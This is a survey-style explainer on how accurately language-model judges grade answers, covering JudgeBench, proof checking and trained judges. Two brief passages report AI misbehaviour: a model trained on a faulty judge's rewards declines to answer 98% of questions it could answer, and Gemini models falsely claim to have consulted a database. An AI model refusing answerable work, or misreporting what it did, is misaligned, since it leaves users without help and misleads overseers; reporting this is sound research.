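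Lin and his colleagues suspected that the correctness of the candidate's answer was influencing the judges' results, so they held it fixed. For each question, let G be 1 if the judge answers it correctly, J be 1 if its verdict is right, and A be 1 if the candidate's answer is correct. The partial correlation between G and J is

r(GJ, given A) = (r(GJ) − r(GA) × r(JA)) / √((1 − r(GA)²) × (1 − r(JA)²))

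where r(GJ) is the ordinary correlation between G and J, and so on. Because A has only two values, this amounts to comparing G and J separately among correct and wrong answers, then pooling the results. A value of 0 means that solving the question makes no difference to the verdict once the candidate's correctness is fixed.

Of the 33 partial correlations in the main results, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. The four highest were for grading another model's verdict or for school mathematics, where the judges made few mistakes. The correlations for MMLU-Pro ranged from 0.13 to 0.29 and are more reliable because they come from 1,400 questions.

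These values are far below what the re-solving model predicts. If a judge solved 70% of ten-option questions and graded by matching the candidate's answers to its own, and half of the candidate's answers were correct, the partial correlation would be about 0.73. So the judges can't have been grading only by comparing the candidate's answers with the ones they would have given.

The judges leaned towards accepting answers. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers each judge accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. Several judges, including Llama 405B, often accepted wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. The prompt asked them to solve the question first, but they could see the candidate's answer while doing so, which may have influenced their solution. In Zhou's experiment, a judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write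 down its own answer first.

The problem with F1 doesn't affect the pairwise results on the finance questions, because every pair has one correct and one wrong answer and the mix is therefore the same in both groups. A general tendency to accept answers also has less effect, because the judge has to choose between the two. Competence therefore seems to matter more in pairwise grading than in Lin's setup, though the studies also differ in their judges, questions and candidates. The single-grading results on the finance questions are easier to doubt, since kappa, like F1, depends on the share of correct answers.

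### The judge's own answer as the reference

A judge makes better use of its competence if it answers the question separately and then receives that answer as the reference. When Lin and colleagues did this, the partial correlations on MMLU-Pro rose to 0.41–0.59. The largest improvement was on wrong answers to questions the judge could solve, where F1 rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97.

Comparing answers with the judge's own makes grading worse on questions that the judge gets wrong. The judge tends to reject correct answers because they don't match its own, and to accept answers that contain the same mistake. A single mistake by the judge can therefore make it misgrade every correct answer to that question.

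Whether the method helps overall depends on what share of the questions the judge can solve. On MMLU-Pro, it improved the results of judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and his co-authors expect this threshold to vary between datasets, and the finance study suggests that it also varies between judges. In that study, GPT-4o's own answers raised its kappa by 0.08 on questions it could answer and lowered it by 0.14 on the others. Kappas can't strictly be averaged, but as a rough guide, GPT-4o would need to solve about 64% of questions for the gains to equal the losses. The same calculation for the average of the five judges gives about 37%.

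### Pairs of answers to mathematics problems

A model can also use its own answer without acting as a judge. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judges two solutions to a mathematics problem and asked whether both, neither, only the first or only the second was correct. The problems came from three datasets, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics.

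The four best judges were right more than 95% of the time when both solutions were correct, and did worst when both were wrong. When exactly one was correct, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right verdict on 66% to 78% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The smallest judge, Gemma 2 2B, scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing at random among the four possible verdicts.

The researchers compared these judges with a majority vote among the two candidates' answers and the judge's own answer to the problem. When the candidates disagree, the vote selects whichever answer matches the judge's own, which is also how a judge chooses under the re-solving model. Averaged over all pairs of candidates, judging never beat the vote, so reading the candidates' solutions gave the judges no advantage over solving the problem and comparing answers.

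When only one of the two solutions was correct, the judges did much better if it came from the stronger candidate model. Llama 3.1 70B was sometimes right on nearly all such pairs, but when the weaker model had the correct solution, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%. Stephan and his co-authors suggest that stronger models write more convincing solutions even when they are wrong, which may have misled the judges. A simple classifier given only the solutions' word choice could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be somewhat predictable this way, since better solutions may also be written differently.

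The same preference does little harm when researchers want to rank models. The large judges picked the stronger model's solutions more often for every pair of models, so they always identified the better one.

### Hard problems and strong candidates

*Variation in Verification* covers many more problems. It separately measures how often judges accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones, so its results, unlike F1 scores, don't depend on the proportion of correct answers. Fifteen models each tried all 4,444 problems 64 times. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it, then had each model grade answers from all fifteen models, including its own.

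The judges' written reasoning suggests why they rejected more correct answers as problems got harder. They often worked out their own answer and compared the candidate's answer to it. On the harder problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections. This figure is approximate because another language model identified the mistakes. More than half of the wrongful rejections must have had some other cause.

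Judges had more trouble detecting wrong answers from strong models. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models' wrong answers often contained contradictions or other obvious mistakes, while strong models tended to make an error early and then reason consistently from it. This supports Stephan's explanation of why judges favor the stronger model.

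Overall, models that solved more problems also graded more accurately. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency among 21 judges on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, although the better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and closely related models. In *Variation in Verification*, the relationship depended on difficulty. Correlations between solving and grading accuracy were above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty, but better solvers had little or no advantage as judges on problems that the models solved only 10% to 30% of the time. In mathematics, grading accuracy on these harder problems leveled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

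Judges can accept too many answers overall, as Lin found, and still wrongly reject more correct answers as problems get harder, as *Variation in Verification* found. Most of that paper's judges accepted over 70% of correct answers, and some also accepted most of the wrong answers from strong candidates. On harder problems, the judges accepted a smaller share of correct answers but were no better at rejecting wrong ones.

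However, judges differ in which error they make more often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of earlier work, reports that language-model judges usually accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. One judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on a set of competition mathematics problems. But a reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to check solutions instead of grading answers directly. Each model's programs were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones.

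When a judge's verdicts serve as training rewards, wrongly rejecting correct answers can teach a model to decline questions it can still answer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models either to answer factual questions or to admit that they didn't know. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge then declined to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it got 94% right.

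### Newer judges

Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models can solve more questions, so they should grade fewer questions badly, but this doesn't show how well they grade the ones they still can't solve. The available results from 2026 give some indication, although they don't separate verdicts by whether the judge could answer each question.

In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), one model checked another's answers to 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. With Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku, the checker accepted 25.0% of correct answers and 32.1% of wrong ones (AUC 0.46), a difference that could be due to chance. With a GPT model and a Gemini model, it accepted 73.5% of correct answers and 36.9% of wrong ones (AUC 0.68). The checker in the Claude pairing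 may have lacked the knowledge to test the answers, but the experiment didn't measure this directly.

A newer model may refuse to answer a question but still grade someone else's answer to it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares the two tasks on facts about lotteries, basketball and financial markets. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer some questions, and Gemini refused most often on the topics where its answers were worst. None of the models refused to check an answer. The Gemini models often claimed to have consulted a database first, although they had no access to web search as far as the researchers could tell.

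## Near-chance results on difficult pairs of answers

Judges grade worst on questions they can't reliably answer, so researchers can use such questions to build a hard test for judges. Tan and colleagues did this in 2024 with JudgeBench, which takes all its pairs of answers from questions that GPT-4o got right only some of the time. As a judge with a simple prompt, GPT-4o earned credit on only 50.86% of the pairs. The best judges of 2026 score about 95% on the same pairs. How the researchers chose the pairs helps explain both results.

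### How JudgeBench selects its pairs

The questions come from three existing datasets, each with a program for checking answers. MMLU-Pro supplies the knowledge questions, LiveBench the reasoning puzzles and competition mathematics, and LiveCodeBench the programming problems. The researchers turned these questions into pairs in five steps:

1. GPT-4o answered each question several times.
2. The dataset's own program marked each answer right or wrong.
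3. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, also marked each answer, ignoring its format. The researchers dropped any answer on which the two disagreed, because the program had usually rejected a correct answer over its formatting.
4. They dropped every question that GPT-4o had answered correctly every time or wrongly every time.
5. For each remaining question, they paired a right answer with a wrong one.

This produced 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. One question asks how much information a noisy channel can carry when its total output power is limited to 2 and the noise has a power of 1. The right answer subtracts the noise, which leaves a signal power of 1 and a capacity of 0.5 bits. The wrong answer uses the same formula, and its only error is to count the whole output as signal, which gives 0.79 bits.

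One model wrote both answers in each pair, so they tend to be similar in style. If two models had written them, a judge could often choose correctly by recognizing the stronger model's writing, or might favor an answer it had written itself.

Each judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. Under the strict scoring rule used here, guessing can produce a score anywhere from 0% to about 50%.

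### Scores in 2024 and early 2025

All the judges below except the first were prompted to give their own answer before comparing the two candidates. Scores are percentages.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 44.16 | 47.96 | 66.07 | 61.90 | 50.86 |
| GPT-4o | 50.65 | 54.08 | 75.00 | 59.52 | 56.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.34 | 66.33 | 66.07 | 64.29 | 64.29 |
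| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.09 | 82.65 | 80.36 | 92.86 | 73.14 |
| o1-preview | 66.23 | 79.59 | 85.71 | 85.71 | 75.43 |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.53 | 89.80 | 87.50 | 100.00 | 80.86 |

Under the strict rule, GPT-4o's 56.57% isn't necessarily close to guessing. Tan and colleagues also conclude that reward models can match much more powerful language models, since the best reward model scored 64.29%, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But under the rule, only Claude could lose credit for changing its choice when the answers were swapped, so its average accuracy over the two orders may have been higher than 64.29%. On coding, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%, the score expected from guessing.

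The last three judges in the table are reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. They improved least on knowledge, measured by the share of GPT-4o's failures that they eliminated. For o3-mini, that share was 100% on coding, 78% on reasoning, 50% on mathematics and 34% on knowledge. Scores rose by fewer percentage points on mathematics than on knowledge, but GPT-4o already scored 75% on mathematics. Knowledge probably improved least by the first measure because extra steps can help a judge solve a logic puzzle but often can't supply a fact it never learned.

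### Solving and judging the same questions

Tan and colleagues also had four of the models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves. The table gives the percentage of questions each model solved and its score as a judge.

| Model | Overall: solved | Overall: judged | Math: solved | Math: judged | Coding: solved | Coding: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.57 | 56.57 | 58.93 | 75.00 | 73.81 | 59.52 |
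| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.57 | 64.29 | 60.71 | 66.07 | 88.10 | 64.29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.71 | 56.86 | 67.86 | 69.64 | 66.67 | 50.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.29 | 47.14 | 37.50 | 64.29 | 64.29 | 26.19 |

The paper gives Llama's solving scores as 63.27% for mathematics and 67.86% for reasoning, but the two are almost certainly swapped. No whole number of correct answers out of 56 in mathematics gives 63.27%, and none out of 98 in reasoning gives 67.86%, but each percentage is possible for the other subject.

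Overall, three of the four models judged answers about as well as they solved the questions themselves. The re-solving model predicts this under the strict scoring rule if a judge chooses by position whenever its own answer matches neither candidate, because the judge then earns credit only on the questions it can solve.

The models' solving and judging scores don't match within individual subjects. All four models judged mathematics better than they solved it, although the difference was only three pairs for Claude and one for Llama. Reading two worked solutions may have helped the judges find the error. On coding, all four did worse as judges than as solvers. Claude solved 88% of the problems but earned credit on only 64% of the pairs. A judge's own program rarely matches either candidate line by line, so writing a correct program doesn't show the judge which candidate works.

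### How selection lowers accuracy

The selection leaves out most questions that are easy for GPT-4o. If it answers each question eight times, a question it solves half the time has a 99% chance of producing both right and wrong answers, while one it solves 99% of the time has only an 8% chance. On the questions that remained, GPT-4o's competence was 0.55.

The selection also makes shared errors more likely. Every wrong answer in JudgeBench is one that GPT-4o has already given, so GPT-4o may well give it again when it acts as the judge. Suppose its competence c is 0.5 and it repeats the mistake in the pair with probability r = 0.4. The formula for shared errors then gives an average accuracy of

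(1 + 0.5 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.55

If the judge were equally competent but its mistakes were spread over many different answers, r would be close to zero and its accuracy would be about 0.75.

Other judges may not be misled by the same mistakes. To test this, the researchers built another 270 pairs in the same way from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's score fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. Four other judges' scores fell by between 0.9 and 7.1 points, so the new pairs were somewhat harder for them too. That added difficulty accounts for less than half of Claude's drop. Self-preference can't explain the rest, because Claude wrote both answers in every pair.

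The ranking of the judges changed too. Claude scored 7.7 points higher than GPT-4o on pairs of GPT-4o's answers, but 9.1 points lower on pairs of Claude's answers. A benchmark built from one model's mistakes therefore puts that model at a disadvantage as a judge.

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) reports a similar effect for judges that handle both images and text. These judges had more trouble comparing two answers of similar length and style from the same model than answers from different models. Their accuracy at comparing two chains of reasoning was mostly between 50% and 70%.

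### Scores in 2026

Current judges get most of the original 350 pairs right. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) reports 93.1% accuracy for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.9% for GPT-5.4 and 88.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. These scores come from showing the two answers in one order only, but reversing the order changed GPT-6 Astra's choice on only 0.9% of pairs, so it must have chosen correctly in both orders on at least 92% of pairs.

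The highest score is Claude Opus 5.5's 94.7%, reported in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), which averages each judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers. Reasoning accounts for much of the progress. GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% with reasoning and 84.4% without it. Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, rose from 65.6% to 84.0% with reasoning, although the higher score comes from only one order.

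Both papers also test decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. One, Jev, scored 78.6% in the tests by Li and colleagues. Across several benchmarks, it trailed GPT-6 by 27.6 points on logic puzzles, 14.3 on mathematics, 12.9 on code and 7.0 on expert knowledge. The gap was smallest on knowledge, where reasoning also helped the judges of 2024 least, but Jev and GPT-6 differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

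Some specialized judges still perform at chance. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested one that compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. This kind of judge has no step in which it could work out an answer. It scored 47.5% on JudgeBench, and the margin of error includes the chance score of 50%.

The high scores don't show how current judges would do on pairs built from their own mistakes, because GPT-4o, a much weaker model, wrote the original pairs. GPT-6 also scored 94.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs, so switching from one old model's pairs to another's made little difference. New pairs from a current model would probably be harder for that model and for other models too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading judges from different companies, compared with 0.07 between leading and open-weight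 judges.

Judges have more room to improve on other hard tests. Models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* than on the original RewardBench, a widely used set of preference pairs. Subramanian gave judges 300 RewardBench 2 questions with four answers each, and Claude Opus 5.5 again did best, at 88.5%. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), judges had to find the faulty steps in a chain of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.2 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5.

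### What hard pairs say about ordinary grading

A judge is right much more often on an ordinary mix of questions than its score on hard pairs suggests. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on JudgeBench, but with the same prompt and scoring rule it scored 79.5% on MT-Bench and 91.0% on a set of ordinary pairs that tests whether answers follow instructions.

Judges that score the same on ordinary pairs can score very differently on hard ones. In tests by Li and colleagues, Jev and GPT-6 both scored 92.5% on RewardBench but were 14.6 points apart on the harder JudgeBench. Skywork, a reward model, beat both on RewardBench with 94.0% but scored only 71.1% on JudgeBench. Human review supported the gap between Jev and GPT-6. Of the 69 JudgeBench pairs on which exactly one of them matched the answer key, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one, and reached no decision on the rest.

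JudgeBench is most relevant when a system generates several answers to one question and a judge picks which to keep. The judge's choice affects whether the user gets a right answer only when some of the answers are right and others are wrong, and JudgeBench selects such questions. Subramanian tested this use directly, with 16 answers to each question. GPT-5.6 picked a correct answer 74.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.2% of the time with reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 picked one 94.6% of the time.

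JudgeBench is less informative about grading single answers, where a judge may accept or reject too many overall. It also leaves out questions that GPT-4o never solved, because there was no right answer to pair with the wrong ones, though such questions do come up in ordinary grading.

Selecting items that other judges got wrong can even push scores far below chance. Li and colleagues sorted the items from three benchmarks by how many of 13 other judges got them wrong. Jev and GPT-6 scored 99.8% and 99.7% on the 3,286 items that all 13 got right, but both scored 9.6% on the 311 that at least ten got wrong. Many of those 311 items had questionable labels, so this way of selecting difficult items also picks up errors in the answer key.

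### Hard tool-calling tasks without a reference

Judges of very different sizes can also get nearly the same score because of how the benchmark measures them. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied tool calling, in which a model must choose which software functions to run to fulfil a request, with what inputs and in what order. They wrote 3,808 tasks, each with a verified sequence of calls, and made harder versions by wording the requests more vaguely.

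A program compared each candidate's tool calls with the verified sequence and scored the choice of tools, the inputs, the order and the coverage of the request, each from 0 to 1. Six judges, from a small open-weight model to GPT-5.4, scored the same four criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge's alignment is 100% minus the average gap between its scores and the program's.

The researchers report that, on the hard tasks without the verified sequence in the prompt, all six judges converged on 77–82%. They call this a ceiling that a larger judge can't overcome and attribute it mainly to the difficulty of the tasks. Averaged over the five candidate models, the judges' alignment differed by less than two points, but alignment varied much more between candidates, from 69.0% to 84.6%.

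The prompt told the judges to give full marks by default, which explains most of this variation. If a judge always gave full marks, its alignment would equal the candidate's average mark from the program (shown in the second column).

| Candidate model | Always giving full marks | Average of the six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 77.2 |
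| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | 79.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5 | 70.6 |

The judges beat this rule by at most 6.6 points and did no better than it for Llama 3.3 70B, so an alignment of about 80% is weak evidence that they could tell good calls from bad ones. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, alignment rose by 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.6 for SmolLM3-3B, but by no more than one point for the other three candidates. They take the small changes as evidence that task difficulty sets the upper limit for capable candidates.

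The program's marks are also an imperfect standard. In one task, the candidate swapped two calls that didn't depend on each other, and the program gave it 0.33 for order, while a judge reasonably gave it full marks. Even with the verified sequence in the prompt, the best judge averaged only 83.4% on hard tasks. Part of the shortfall from 100% is unavoidable, because the program can give 0.33 and a judge must round that to 0 or 0.5.

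### Trained judges and newer models' answers

Many developers train a smaller model to judge, using answers from the models available at the time. Newer models make different mistakes, so such a judge may become less accurate as the models it judges improve. Singh and colleagues tested this with pairs much like JudgeBench's, in which the same model wrote both the right answer and the wrong one.

They divided nine candidate models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. The newest model dates from March 2025. They then trained three open-weight models as judges, using three training methods for each, and measured their order-consistent accuracy.

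All nine judges trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot, but a mismatch between training and test answers also matters, since eight of the nine judges trained on the newer answers did worse on the older ones. On the newer answers, judges trained on newer answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher than those trained on older ones.

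Replacing an old judge with one trained on newer answers reduces accuracy on older models' answers only slightly, if at all. The change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. Developers can also continue training the old judge on newer answers. With one training method, this reduced the drop in accuracy on newer answers from 5.5 points to 2.9 for one judge, from 3.2 to 0.8 for another and from 1.6 to 0.4 for the third.

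Judges lost more accuracy on new questions than on answers from new candidate models. Singh and colleagues compared the judges' accuracy on newly generated answers to training questions with their accuracy on questions they had never seen. In 17 of 18 comparisons the judges did worse on the unseen questions, by up to 10.2 points, and the largest judge usually lost the most. The judges may have done better on the training questions because they had learned the right answers, which would let them grade new answers without solving the questions.

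## Checking mathematics and code without solving the problem

A judge that can't solve a problem may still be able to check an answer to it. For example, a judge that doesn't know how to solve cubic equations can confirm that x = 3 is a solution of x³ − 7x − 6 = 0 by substituting 3 for x and getting 27 − 21 − 6 = 0. The re-solving model leaves out this kind of check.

This kind of checking also works for problems that went unsolved for decades. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 with the model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture implies that polynomial maps with a certain property never send two different points to the same place. The disproof is an explicit map that has the property but sends two different points to the same place. Checking it takes only algebra, and other people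 verified it by computer within a day.

### Kinds of check

Checks differ in what a pass leaves open:

| Check | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Substituting an answer back | The answer is not a solution | Whether there are other solutions |
| Checking one step of a proof | That step doesn't follow | Errors in the other steps |
| Units and boundary cases | The formula is wrong | Errors that keep the units and those cases right |
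| Running tests | The program fails on that input | Inputs that nobody tested |
| Formal proof checker | The formal proof is invalid | Whether the formal statement matches the question |

If the question had asked for every solution to the cubic equation, 3 alone would be a wrong answer because −1 and −2 also work, but substituting 3 into the equation would not reveal that they were missing.

Tests can expose a faulty program in a similar way. Suppose a program should find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list, using at least one number. The candidate's program starts with a best sum of 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. For the list −3, −1, −2, the right answer is −1, but the program returns 0. The judge can catch this error by working out the answer for this one short list, without writing a correct program.

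A check can be useful even if it misses most errors. If it accepts every correct answer and rejects a share d of the wrong ones, the true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 1 − d, so the AUC is (1 + d) / 2. A check that rejects 30% of wrong answers therefore gives an AUC of 0.65, even if the judge can't solve any of the problems.

Formal proof checkers such as Lean provide the strictest check. The proof must be written in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. This works even for proofs far too long for a person to read, such as Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, which runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. But the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Liu notes that critics raised this objection to a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid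 flow that OpenAI released in September 2026.

### Generating, verifying and choosing answers

Whether checking is easier than solving depends on the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compare three tasks by imagining a program that does each one perfectly:

- Generating means producing an acceptable answer to a question.
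- Verifying means deciding whether a given answer is acceptable.
- Choosing means picking the correct answer from a list that is guaranteed to contain one.

Choosing between one right and one wrong answer is easier than grading a single answer. A judge that can grade single answers perfectly can also choose from a pair, by checking each answer in turn. The reverse doesn't hold, because choosing relies on the guarantee that one answer is correct and gives the judge no way to reject a wrong answer shown alone.

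If a question has only one acceptable answer, a perfect generator can check a proposed answer by producing its own and comparing the two. A verifier can also generate an answer, but only by trying candidates until one passes, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Generating is the harder task for such questions if, as is usually assumed, P ≠ NP (roughly, some problems are quick to check but not quick to solve).

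Generating a correct answer is easier when many answers are acceptable. If a fraction a of all possible answers is acceptable, guessing at random and checking each guess with a perfect verifier takes 1/a attempts on average. But a model can no longer reliably verify an answer by comparing it with its own, because the two may differ when both are right. Suppose a judge can solve 90% of a set of free-text questions, each with ten equally likely acceptable answers. Its answer matches a correct candidate answer only 9% of the time, so its AUC is about 0.55 if it grades by matching. With one acceptable answer per question, its AUC would be 0.95.

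Verifying can then be harder than generating. Chandak and colleagues give the example of producing two networks with different structures, which is easy because one can have more links than the other. But to verify an arbitrary pair, a judge must show that no relabelling of the points makes the two networks identical. Chandak and colleagues call this task NP-hard. Nobody has proved that, but it is certainly harder than producing such a pair.

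Verifying an answer is hard when no simple test separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, as with many open-ended questions. A judge of proofs, for example, has to distinguish an unusual but valid argument from one with a hidden gap. Having many acceptable answers doesn't always make verifying hard. There are infinitely many odd numbers, but the last digit is enough to recognize one.

Chandak and colleagues also measured the three abilities in models of different sizes. The models were much better at choosing than at verifying or generating, and their accuracy on those two was similar. But a model got credit for verifying only if it accepted the correct option and rejected every wrong one. If its errors were independent, a model that judged each option correctly 95% of the time would get all ten right on only about 60% of questions. The similar scores therefore don't mean that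 checking one answer is as hard as producing one.

### Checking a proof step by step

A judge can check a proof step by step, but it can't grade the proof by comparing it with one of its own, because two valid proofs of the same theorem can look completely different. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 80 problems from recent mathematics olympiads, most of them open-ended. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions divided into steps, and 52 annotators labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. Each solution took 90 minutes to grade on average and then went through three rounds of review.

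A step counted as correct only if it was valid, sufficiently justified and free of any earlier error. If step 1 states that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both steps count as wrong. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct, but only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout.

The table shows results for six of the 29 judges. All figures except AUC are percentages. For the last column, the judges had to identify the first wrong step in each faulty solution.

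| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | AUC | First error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 21.3 | 0.87 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 21.4 | 0.83 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 38.3 | 0.78 | 49.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 56.3 | 0.71 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 85.9 | 0.56 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4 | 89.9 | 0.54 | 1.3 |

The weaker judges accepted almost everything. In one case, the judge Seed-OSS-36B accepted a step in which a candidate treated a claim as true in general after proving it for only a single value. Pandit and colleagues note that the ranking of the judges roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, so even checking single steps may require some of that ability. Longer reasoning improved gpt-oss-20B considerably, while a majority vote over as many as 16 short attempts made almost no difference.

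Pandit and colleagues then had the three candidate models check their own solutions. On nearly every problem, each model labelled a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that verifying tends to be easier than solving.

This comparison favors verifying, because a judge can be right about half the steps by guessing, while a writer cannot produce half of an olympiad proof that way. A judge that accepts every step is right about exactly the steps that were correct, so its score always equals the writer's. A judge that guesses at random scores higher than the writer wherever fewer than half the steps are correct.

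A judge with almost no ability can therefore come out ahead. If a share s of the steps is correct, the share that a judge labels correctly is

s × true positive rate + (1 − s) × (1 − false positive rate)

With s = 0.58, Llama's rates give an accuracy of 61%. Llama would seem to verify better than the candidates solved, even though it accepted 90% of the wrong steps. The rule about earlier errors widens this gap. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 4 and every later step depends on that one, the writer scores 30%, but a judge that spots the one mistake can label all ten steps correctly.

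GPT-5's verdicts on whole solutions are better evidence that a judge can check work it couldn't have produced. It accepted 86% of the correct solutions and 6% of the faulty ones, for an AUC of 0.90. Under the re-solving model with free-text answers, a judge would need to be able to solve about 80% of the problems to do this well. GPT-5 and Gemini together wrote only 38 correct solutions out of 128, and although GPT-5 wrote more of the correct ones, it probably didn't come close to 80%. The marking was strict, though, so GPT-5 may have been able to solve some problems but lost credit for leaving out a justification.

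### Grading whole proofs

Models can now write proofs faster than experts can read them, so researchers want judges to remove the bad ones first. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, argue that such a judge should almost never reject a correct proof, since that could lose a discovery. They limit the share of correct proofs a judge may reject, for example to 5%, and then try to reject as many wrong ones as possible. If a share p of the proofs is correct, the number that experts must read for each correct one they receive is

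1 + (1 − p) × false positive rate / (p × true positive rate)

Suppose one proof in 20 is correct and the judge accepts 95% of the correct ones. If it also accepts 64% of the wrong proofs, the experts read about 14 accepted proofs for each correct one. If it accepts 42%, they read about nine.

OSVerify separates finding possible errors in a proof from confirming them. A model first reads the whole proof and then smaller parts of it, listing anything that might be wrong. A second model votes 16 times on whether each suspected error is real, and the system rejects the proof if any one error gets enough votes. On proofs from research mathematics, gpt-oss-120B had an AUC of 0.90 when judging single suspected errors and 0.68 when judging whole proofs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some suspected errors may be easy to dismiss.

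The next table gives the percentage of wrong proofs that gpt-oss-120B rejected under the 5% limit. The problems come from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, from Hard2Verify and from current research.

| Method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Vote of 16 verdicts | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify, second model trained | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

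A zero means that the method rejected more than 5% of the correct proofs, not that it missed every error.

OSVerify would probably do worse in practice than reported. Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds on the same proofs they used to report results. Each set has only 35 to 50 correct proofs, so the 5% limit allows one or two wrongful rejections. In the Putnam set, the correct proofs are official solutions and the wrong ones come from models, so differences in style may have helped the judge. Training helped most on this set, and the training data included other Putnam problems.

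With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues checked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions still held. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory, after 12 rounds of AI review had found none. These cases don't show how often OSVerify raises false alarms.

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 olympiad proofs, with a reference solution in the prompt. When a proof needed all three votes to pass, the judges accepted 78% of the proofs that human experts had passed and 7% of those the experts had failed. With a majority vote, they accepted 91% and 16%. The experts had failed about two thirds of all the proofs, so even under the unanimous rule, about one in seven accepted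 proofs was a failure.

The reference solutions seem to have made up for the judges' lack of ability. On a sample of 200 proofs, the best cheap model agreed with the experts about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 did, at roughly a hundredth of the cost. Grayzel contrasts this with an earlier study in which the judges had no reference solutions and cheap judges were about 10% less accurate than leading ones.

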